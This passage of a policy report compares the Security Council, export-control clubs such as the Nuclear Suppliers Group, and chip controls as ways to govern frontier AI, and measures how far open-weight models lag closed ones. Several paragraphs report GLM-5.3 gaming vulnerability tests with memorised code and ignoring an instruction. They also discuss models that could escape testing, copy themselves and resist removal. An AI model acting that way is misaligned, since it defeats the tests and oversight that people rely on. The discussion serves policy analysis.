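An expiry date would solve that problem but create another, since any permanent member could then end the arrangement by vetoing its renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions, which Russia had voted for, remained in force, but the UN's experts no longer checked whether states were obeying them. A Council limit on AI training could lose its inspectors in the same way.

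China's vote is harder to predict. China might oppose a limit because it could lock in the American lead and would require independent experts to inspect Chinese companies. But if Beijing expected an American veto, it could support the resolution without having to obey it. A Chinese vote in favour would therefore be weak evidence that China would accept limits. Russia might abstain, because a limit would mostly slow other countries' companies, or veto the resolution on the ground that each state should decide on such controls for itself. Britain and France have not used their vetoes since 1989 and would probably try to amend the text.

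### Does the veto make the Council useless?

The obvious objection is that the veto protects the states that most need restraining. The usual reply is that a serious limit could not work without their consent anyway. If the other fourteen members ordered the United States to stop a training run, nobody could make it obey, so a veto would only show earlier that the measure was going to fail.

This reply is right about the United States and China, but it justifies only two of the five vetoes. If the two countries agreed on a limit and wanted it to apply everywhere, Russia could block it in the Council over an unrelated dispute about Ukraine, even though frontier training hardly depends on Russian consent. A permanent member could also veto sanctions against a friendly country to which a developer had moved to escape the limit.

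The Council therefore looks more useful for extending an agreement than for making one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent. The five permanent members, Germany and the EU negotiated it with Tehran outside the Council, which then endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and tied its own sanctions to it. Similarly, if the United States and China agreed on a duty to report escaped models, a resolution could require every state with large data centres to do the same. Russia would have less reason to object to a reporting duty that left each state in charge of its own controls.

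### Lawmaking by fifteen

The other 178 UN members have a different complaint, which many of them raised in 2004. The Charter makes the Council responsible for dealing with threats, and critics argued that the Council was not meant to write general laws for every country. India, which had no seat at the time, warned that such lawmaking would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that a body whose permanent members all kept nuclear weapons should oversee non-proliferation, but voted for the final text.

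The complaint would be at least as strong for AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, a discussion between Goldberg and Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, raises another difficulty. Governments agree that AI carries risks, but developed and developing countries differ sharply over which ones. Somalia's president used the 2025 debate to warn of "digital colonialism". If the Council's fifteen members decided which AI risks threaten peace, their decision would probably reflect the fears of the five with vetoes more than those of other countries.

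Elected members have some protection, because a resolution backed by all five permanent members still needs votes from at least four of the ten elected members. Any seven of them can therefore block it by withholding support. This protects only the states that hold a seat that year. But elected members sometimes want the Council to do more. The ambassador of Liberia, an elected member, told the September 2026 meeting that hesitation today could lead to catastrophe tomorrow.

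The complaint also matters in practice, because a parliament has less reason to hurry when it had no part in making a rule. Some governments could not carry out the rule quickly even if they agreed with it. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology. A resolution on AI-assisted weapons would need to come with help in drafting laws and training police, or the reports might arrive as slowly as they did after 2004.

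The sponsors could partly answer the objection by taking their text to the General Assembly first. A large majority there would show that the rule had support well beyond the Council's fifteen members, but it would not remove the veto. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Only five states voted against it, but they included two permanent members, the United States and Russia.

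## Supplier regimes as a model

Governments can stop their companies exporting a dangerous technology without the Security Council's permission. If only a few countries can supply what a weapons programme needs, they may be able to deny it to others without wider agreement. This works only if buyers cannot easily make the item themselves and no supplier fills orders that another has refused.

Four export-control regimes are based on this idea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the best example for AI because its founding members included two rival superpowers.

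### From India's test to a suppliers' club

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the test did not violate it. The Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers, had been meeting since 1971 to decide which exports the treaty covered. Its decisions were not binding, and it wanted export conditions that allowed "fair commercial competition", according to a history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). A supplier that refuses a sale alone may lose the order to a rival.

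France, a major nuclear supplier, was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) when it met in London in 1975 with Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. These seven and several other governments, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common guidelines in 1978 and then let the group lapse for more than a decade. They revived it after discovering that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to build controlled equipment. In 1992 the members added a second control list for "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

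The group describes its current procedures in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, circulated on its behalf. Suppose a Japanese company receives an order for high-strength aluminium tubes, which a buyer could use in bicycles or in uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

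1. Control list. The members' experts have already described the sensitive grades of aluminium on a shared list. They aim to list only goods that are "significant" and "controllable", and they discuss dropping those that have become too widely available to control, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).
2. National licence. The guidelines are not legally binding, so each member applies them through its own law. The company asks the Japanese government for a licence, and the group has no say in the answer. Since 2004 the guidelines have also covered unlisted goods meant for a weapons programme.
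3. Refusal notice. If Japan refuses, it tells the other members. An amendment that EDAM (2012) reproduces asks for particular restraint with sensitive exports to a country where more than one member has refused buyers.
4. No undercutting. The buyer may then try a German company. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the rule for this case a "no undercut policy", but by the group's own account Germany only has to consult Japan before approving the sale.
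5. Consensus. Any change to the lists or guidelines needs the agreement of all 48 members.

The group costs very little to run. It has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records, the United States runs its information system and Germany hosts its website.

The NSG can be so small because the IAEA does the inspecting. Since 1992, members have required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities as a condition of new nuclear exports. Suppliers offer access to technology in return for verification. No existing inspectorate could play the same part for AI.

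### The exemption for India

In 2008 the members waived that condition for India, whose nuclear test had led them to form the group. The United States had agreed in 2005 to seek civilian nuclear trade with India and needed the other members' consent. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, members could supply the inspected facilities, although India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

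Supporters of the waiver could point out that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted it, but they gave way under American pressure. The episode suggests that a consensus rule protects small members less than it appears to when a large member is determined to get its way.

China has been just as stubborn in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it joined in 2004. It later sold Pakistan more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them, and since 2016 it has been the main obstacle to India's membership.

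### The other three regimes

The other regimes have similar lists and also leave licensing to national governments.

| Regime | Founded | What it controls | Members | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and dual-use goods | 48 states | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Goods usable for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | No | No |
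| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could carry such weapons | 35 states | No | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics | 42 states | No | Yes |

The Australia Group is the most relevant regime to biological misuse of AI because its export control lists cover pathogens and laboratory equipment. An attacker with a model's advice would still need some of these. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it because some doubted its record on missile exports.

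Wassenaar covers many of the goods that go into computing, but its rules are weaker. A member can approve a sale that another member has refused, and has to report this afterwards only for certain goods. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western officials have complained that Russia blocks many proposed additions to the control lists. In 2024 the United States and several allies got around this by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the Arrangement.

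A club has to balance how many suppliers it includes against how quickly it can reach decisions. The European Leadership Network (2023) noted that many states outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group can now export sensitive goods, but that admitting more of them makes consensus harder.

### The complaint about peaceful technology

China and many developing countries object that these clubs keep peaceful technology from them. China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The resolution notes "with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" persist. It calls for "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" in place of selective ones, and for control arrangements that any state can join.

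The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so slightly less than half the states that took part supported it. A second resolution followed in December 2022.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 co-sponsors at the committee stage, including Pakistan, Cuba and Algeria. Four of the 27 (China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan) were members of the NSG. Their membership made their criticism of selective clubs awkward, although China was outside the other three regimes and had tried to join the missile regime.

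The complaint has a good basis in the NPT, which gives its parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. A smaller group of suppliers then added conditions that the other parties had no part in writing. In 2008 the group also gave India much of the access that NPT parties had received for renouncing nuclear weapons, without requiring India to do the same.

The NSG replies that few parties to the treaty have ever been refused listed goods, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Most members are themselves importers and must give the same assurances as other buyers. The group also argues that controls help trade, because a government will approve an export more readily if it trusts the buyer to use the goods peacefully.

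Outsiders cannot check the claim about refusals because the notices are confidential. The figures would also leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. The suppliers have a better argument against universal membership, which is that in a body that works by consensus, a government planning a secret weapons programme could block controls on the goods it needed.

### Chips

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like nuclear equipment because they are physical, few companies can make them, and a developer needs thousands for a frontier model. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Japanese companies make other essential equipment, and American companies design most of the leading AI chips.

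The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands followed with controls on equipment in 2023. In October 2023 the United States tightened its equipment rules, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch ones, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The three governments had produced something close to a shared control list without founding a regime. None of them can veto changes the way Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they also have no published rule for consulting one another about refused export licenses.

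Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, is broader. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign the founding declaration (KBS World, *Pax Silica*). It joined the following June, a gain that *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) attributed to ASML's importance. By then Pax Silica had 21 participants, including the EU (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). One of them, Kazakhstan, joined WAICO three weeks later.

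On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco (reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They agreed to protect "sensitive technologies" whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or economic leverage, and to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chain security. The Netherlands did not sign. The text contains no control list, no system of refusal notices and no promise not to undercut one another, so Pax Silica is not yet a supplier regime. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, has said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

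US controls depend little on the group. The next day, the United States released a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of remote computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also affects Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, which had all just signed the San Francisco Declaration. It requires licences for most chip exports to the first two and makes it harder for Israeli chip designers to have their chips made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The leading supplier in Pax Silica thus sets conditions for its partners, whereas NSG members agree on conditions and apply them to one another as well as to outsiders.

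### Model weights

A government could also control the trained parameters, or weights, of a finished model. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 by requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not those of open-weight models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the administration removed the control on weights.

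China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which cites American controls on model weights as evidence that Washington prefers exclusive blocs. The November rule undercuts that example, but the rest of the institute's complaint, which is about chips, still stands. The US government can also restrict models in other ways, such as its June order to Anthropic about foreign nationals.

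### Certifying countries

Supplier regimes withhold goods from buyers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed withholding access to markets as well. States would create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum safety standards. Each state's own regulator would license and monitor its developers, and the organisation would audit the regulator. If the regulator met the standards, the organisation would certify the whole country.

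Certified states would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In a stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments usually have to act together to punish a violator, but under this rule the restrictions would apply unless governments acted together to lift them.

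Aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines but cannot ground a plane. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet those standards. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to supervise them properly.

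Certifying countries has advantages over an inspectorate like the IAEA. National regulators would deal with the companies, so American developers would not have to admit foreign inspectors who might learn their secrets. Countries with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The proposal also lets a small group of states start and others join later.

The import ban looks much harder to apply than the aviation rule, because airport officials know which country an airline comes from, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Barring uncertified companies from selling their models or chatbots directly would be easier.

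### Would a trade penalty be enough?

The economist William Nordhaus made a similar proposal for global warming in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to let them bear the cost. Members of his proposed club would all adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stayed out. In his model, agreements without penalties achieved very little, but small tariffs could create a large, stable club that cut emissions substantially.

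A government joins if *b* + *p* > *c*, where *b* is what the country gains from its own restraint, *p* is the penalty it avoids by joining, and *c* is the cost of complying. For climate change, *b* is small for most countries because the benefits of one country's emissions cuts are spread across the world. The tariff raises *p* until joining is worthwhile.

For a country without frontier developers, the cost of adopting AI safety standards (*c*) would be modest and losing access to chips or large markets would hurt, so a penalty might well persuade it to join. For the United States or China, *c* includes the chance of losing a race that Trump says decides everything. If he is right, no plausible tariff would be large enough to persuade either country to join.

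But a country that restrains its own AI developers may gain more from doing so than a country that cuts its own pollution, since a model that escapes in California could damage Californian hospitals first. A government that took this danger seriously might accept limits even without the threat of a penalty. Whether the two leading countries would join probably depends more on how dangerous they think frontier AI is than on the size of the tariff.

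The penalty also depends on which countries are already members. A European club that shut out American AI would cut its own companies off from most of the best models, and the United States could retaliate. If both the United States and China were members, other countries would have little choice but to join. The United States is prepared to use trade in this way for its own ends, and under the November rule it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls.

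### Where AI differs from nuclear exports

Private companies hold the most capable models and sell access to millions of customers. A nuclear regulator can study each order for centrifuge parts, but no official could review every question customers ask a model, and answering them involves no shipment of goods. A government could more easily license the release of a model, or license the small number of customers who want versions with weaker safeguards.

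Software is also easy to copy. Customs can seize a shipment of aluminium tubes, but a stolen model can cross a border over the internet. The NSG's experts consider dropping goods from their list when the goods become too common to control, and a published model might reach that point within days. A supplier regime for models would therefore have to act before publication and would have no power over models already available.

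The biggest difference is that China is both one of the two main suppliers of capable AI models and the main target of the chip controls. In 1975 the American and Soviet governments both had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. They could agree on exports because neither was the target. The chip controls look more like CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, than like the NSG. The Soviet Union did not help to run CoCom, and China is unlikely to help enforce rules meant to slow its own companies.

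### With or without China

A club without China could be useful for controlling chips. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have most of the important chip companies, and the first three have already shown that they can align their rules. The five could agree to deny chips to any developer that trains dangerous models without safeguards, wherever it is based.

However, the club could not stop Chinese companies from publishing models, and Beijing would have less reason to restrain them while others were trying to hold China back. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, China's Foreign Ministry repeated its opposition to closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. It does about 90% of the world's rare earth processing, and its export controls, suspended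 until 10 January 2027, could then return, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*.

A club that included China could not sensibly coordinate chip controls, but it could try to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, whom neither China nor the United States wants to arm. The Chinese institute that attacked American controls also said that cooperation was still feasible on some subjects, including models that could help make biological weapons.

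The Nuclear Suppliers Group's procedures could be adapted for frontier AI. Members would agree on a test of whether a model gives serious help with a pathogen or a large cyber attack, and put any model that does on a shared list. A developer would need its government's permission to publish a listed model or sell a version without safeguards. If the United States refused to supply a suspicious laboratory, it would warn China, and Chinese companies would not supply that laboratory without consultation. Officials on both sides would have to decide how much intelligence to reveal in such warnings, but there might be few enough cases to handle one by one.

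Requiring consensus would be a serious risk, because China or the United States could block an update to the list during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. AI changes far faster than centrifuges, so a list that went a year without an update could be of little use. The members could reduce the risk by agreeing on the test in advance and letting technical staff add any model that failed it, without a new vote. China would probably still ask for relief from chip controls as a condition of joining, and as long as Washington refuses to negotiate over those controls, it would have to offer something else.

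## Whether a small group can contain the risk

A club can withhold a dangerous capability only while no one outside it has that capability. If about ten companies in two countries could keep the most capable models to themselves for years, the other 191 governments would have little to add. If anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, the club's rules can no longer control access, just as the number of possible attackers grows. Supporters of clubs and supporters of the United Nations therefore disagree partly about how fast frontier capability spreads.

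### Who can build frontier models

According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the leading public model in late 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Moonshot's main rivals in China were Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. With Elon Musk's xAI, that makes ten companies, all American or Chinese.

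Computing power is even more concentrated. According to the UN's Panel, the United States has three-quarters of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps little because China is short of advanced chips and memory. On paper, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip does 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so the countries that host those data centres also have some control over the supply.

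This distribution favours a small group, but a country that could never train a frontier model can still run one that somebody else has published.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The time since that date was that day's lag.

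This test is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of comparisons, which the researchers recalculated many times from resampled results to account for uncertainty in the scores. When they required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Six months may still understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

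Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills, which are closer to catastrophic risk. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek's model did worse.

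In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and AISI cautioned that the results do not cover other capabilities. The results also could not show whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April.

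Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours tighter controls on China, but a broader measure also suggests that the gap is small. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's cyber index to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

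Estimates for the same model can differ considerably. The American institute CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind across five fields, including cybersecurity. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the possibility of a political agenda, because CAISI reported a widening gap while an independent index showed a steady one. But CAISI (2026) later found GLM-5.2 comparable to American models from six months earlier overall and four months earlier on cyber, and the cyber figure matches the British estimate.

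A high score can also come partly from memorization. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorization need not distort the measured lag between open and closed models, but real targets may be harder than the tests suggest.

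Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable range for how long open-weight models take to catch up on general and cyber skills. None of these studies measured that lag for help with pathogens.

### Cheaper to train, run and copy

Followers can also reach a given level of capability with fewer resources. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and it scored nearly as high on Epoch AI's index (148 against 150). Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about a tenth as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian.

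Running a model costs much less than training one. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch researchers found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

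A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's skill by *distillation*, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that progress came from distillation rather than the laboratories' own research. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and try to block bulk copying. These defences give them some influence over how far followers lag behind, since a follower can distil only a model it can query.

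### The lag and the diplomatic calendar

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four months, one of similar ability would arrive in August. The table assumes that a government proposed a new international measure in April and counts forward by the number of calendar months each venue took in the past.

| Venue | From proposal to first output | Months | Same speed from April 2026 |
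|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Agreement to talk, May 2026; channel announced, September 2026 | 4 | August 2026 |
| AI summits | British announcement, June 2023; Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 5 | September 2026 |
| G7 | Hiroshima process, May 2023; code of conduct, October 2023 | 5 | September 2026 |
| Network of safety institutes | Seoul summit, May 2024; first joint test, November 2024 | 6 | October 2026 |
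| Security Council | Bush's proposal, September 2003; resolution 1540, April 2004 | 7 | November 2026 |
| WAICO | Li's proposal, July 2025; treaty signed, July 2026 | 12 | April 2027 |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, September 2024; first report and meeting, July 2026 | 22 | February 2028 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test, May 1974; guidelines published, 1978 | More than 40 | Late 2029 |

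If the lag is four months, only the US–China talks would finish in time, and by then they had produced only an announcement. The channel was still not working after six months. If the lag is six or seven months, the summits, the G7 and the safety institutes would also finish in time, but their first outputs were a declaration, a voluntary code and a pilot test. Resolution 1540 was the only output in the table that bound every state, and many states took years to implement it.

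The comparison is unfair to the UN in one way, because the UN spent most of its 22 months setting up the Panel and will not have to do that again. No venue, large or small, seems able to start negotiating about a dangerous capability after it appears and finish before others have it. Governments would have to agree on a rule in advance, for example that no developer may publish a model that passes a certain hacking test, and then apply it as soon as a model passes.

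This weakens the claim that clubs are better because they are faster. Clubs are at least a year faster than the UN, but most still take longer than four months. Their main advantage is that their members have legal power over the developers and can order them to wait while diplomats negotiate.

### What could change the lag

Restricting releases would lengthen the lag most directly. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If Beijing stopped foreigners from downloading Chinese models, as its agencies have reportedly discussed, the wait for the next strong open-weight model could be much longer. Such a ban would not affect existing copies, and Chatham House cites nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

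A Chinese restriction might not last if American companies filled the gap. Mark Zuckerberg wants lower American barriers to open models, and Nvidia already publishes some. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Leaving them out is hard to defend if the aim is to slow their spread.

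Chip controls work more slowly, by making the next model harder to train. After the United States tightened its rules on renting chips, Zhipu reportedly delayed its planned releases. Tom's Hardware suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months if defences against distillation also hold. This is a loose estimate based on several news reports. DeepSeek is also moving to Huawei chips. Even nine months would be less time than China took to get its WAICO treaty signed.

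Safety measures can also shrink a club's lead over countries outside it. If American companies paused for four months and Chinese companies did not, the Americans could lose most of their lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Without a clear answer, a club could keep postponing restraint to get further ahead. An agreement that included China would avoid much of this problem because both sides would slow down together.

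### The least careful actor and the leading developer

Some harms can come from anyone with a certain capability, so safety depends on the least careful of them. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. With *n* holders, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five holders and 87% for 200. The numbers are invented, but they show why good behaviour by the first five companies cannot make up for many careless users elsewhere. A rule against such harms must eventually reach every country where someone could run the model.

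Other harms require a capability that only the most advanced developers have. For these harms, the number of actors to govern stays small, and rules that bind those developers may be enough. A universal treaty would mostly add countries that have no such developers to restrain.

When open-weight models catch up, a risk that only the leading developer could cause becomes one that anyone can cause, unless people have built defences in the meantime.

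Biological misuse is the clearest example of a risk that depends on the least careful developer. A single group could cause a pandemic without the newest model, as long as the one it used was good enough. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do. A club could delay the spread of better advice by keeping the strongest models closed, but a delay of a few months leaves little time to prepare for a new pathogen. An attacker still needs materials and a place to work, so the most important universal rules may be those for laboratories and their suppliers.

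Anyone can launch a cyber attack, but software companies can repair flaws within days, so a short lead over attackers is useful. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with helping defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. A club can bring together the developers, software companies and national cyber agencies, which are best placed to use such a lead.

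Finding a flaw protects no one until users install the repair. Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. A small group can therefore protect itself fairly well during the lag, but countries with few security staff would be exposed when it ends. The strongest safety argument for including these countries is that they need early access to the repairs and people to install them.

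Loss of control seems at first to be a risk that only the leading developers can cause, because the system hardest to control will probably be among the most capable. It could escape during testing, before anyone outside the company has used it. Rules for the ten or so companies near the frontier would cover that case, provided both the United States and China applied them.

The small group's advantage lasts only if later copies are less dangerous than the first system. In one test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did. The violation was minor, but anyone can run this model without supervision. If such models become able to copy themselves and resist removal, any careless user could let one escape. Defenders with newer models might contain it, but nobody has yet shown whether they could.

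### What would favour each side

The case for a small group would be stronger if the lag grew beyond a year on private tests as well as public ones, or if China and the United States both stopped publishing their most capable models. It would also help to have evidence that defenders usually finish repairs before open-weight models catch up, particularly evidence from hospitals and poorer countries as well as large software companies.

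The case for a universal venue would be stronger if evaluators found that an open-weight model gave novices real help in laboratory work with pathogens. It would also be stronger if a country other than the United States or China produced frontier-level models, or if investigators traced serious incidents to open-weight models running outside those two countries. The most useful missing figure is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. The safety institutes could estimate this by giving both kinds of model the same private tests, as AISI did for hacking.

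## Technical capacity, access to models and secrecy

Very few bodies could run private tests of AI models' biological skills comparable to AISI's hacking tests. Members of the UN, the G7 or WAICO could agree on a rule against dangerous models, but they could not tell whether a model complied unless someone they trusted had examined it.

### What a serious assessment needs

Expert staff are the hardest resource to do without. A biologist can tell a correct laboratory protocol from one that only looks correct, and an engineer can tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the test was flawed. A team without this expertise may get poor results from a capable model and wrongly report that the model is safe.

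Testing with too little computing power can lead to the same mistake, because an AI agent with a larger budget may finish an attack it would otherwise abandon halfway. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

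Evaluators need access to a model before release, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. They need to test a version without safeguards to see how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, as well as the finished version to see how likely the safeguards are to fail.

Training records can reveal whether a model learned from dangerous biological data or had already seen the test questions. Incident logs show how it behaved in real use, including inside the company. Evaluators seldom get these records. The Oxford researcher Ben Harack writes in *AI Verification* (2026) that developers usually give them only "black box" access, meaning they can ask the model questions but not inspect its training data, algorithms or weights.

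Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that testing only the products a company sells also misses models it uses privately, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and show them something else.

### Five bodies compared

Britain has the best-equipped public evaluators. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

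The American centre, CAISI, changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. It has stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

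The Trump administration is bringing CAISI closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials would report to Trump's science adviser and his cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but foreign governments will have less reason to trust results that pass through the White House, and they cannot use unpublished results.

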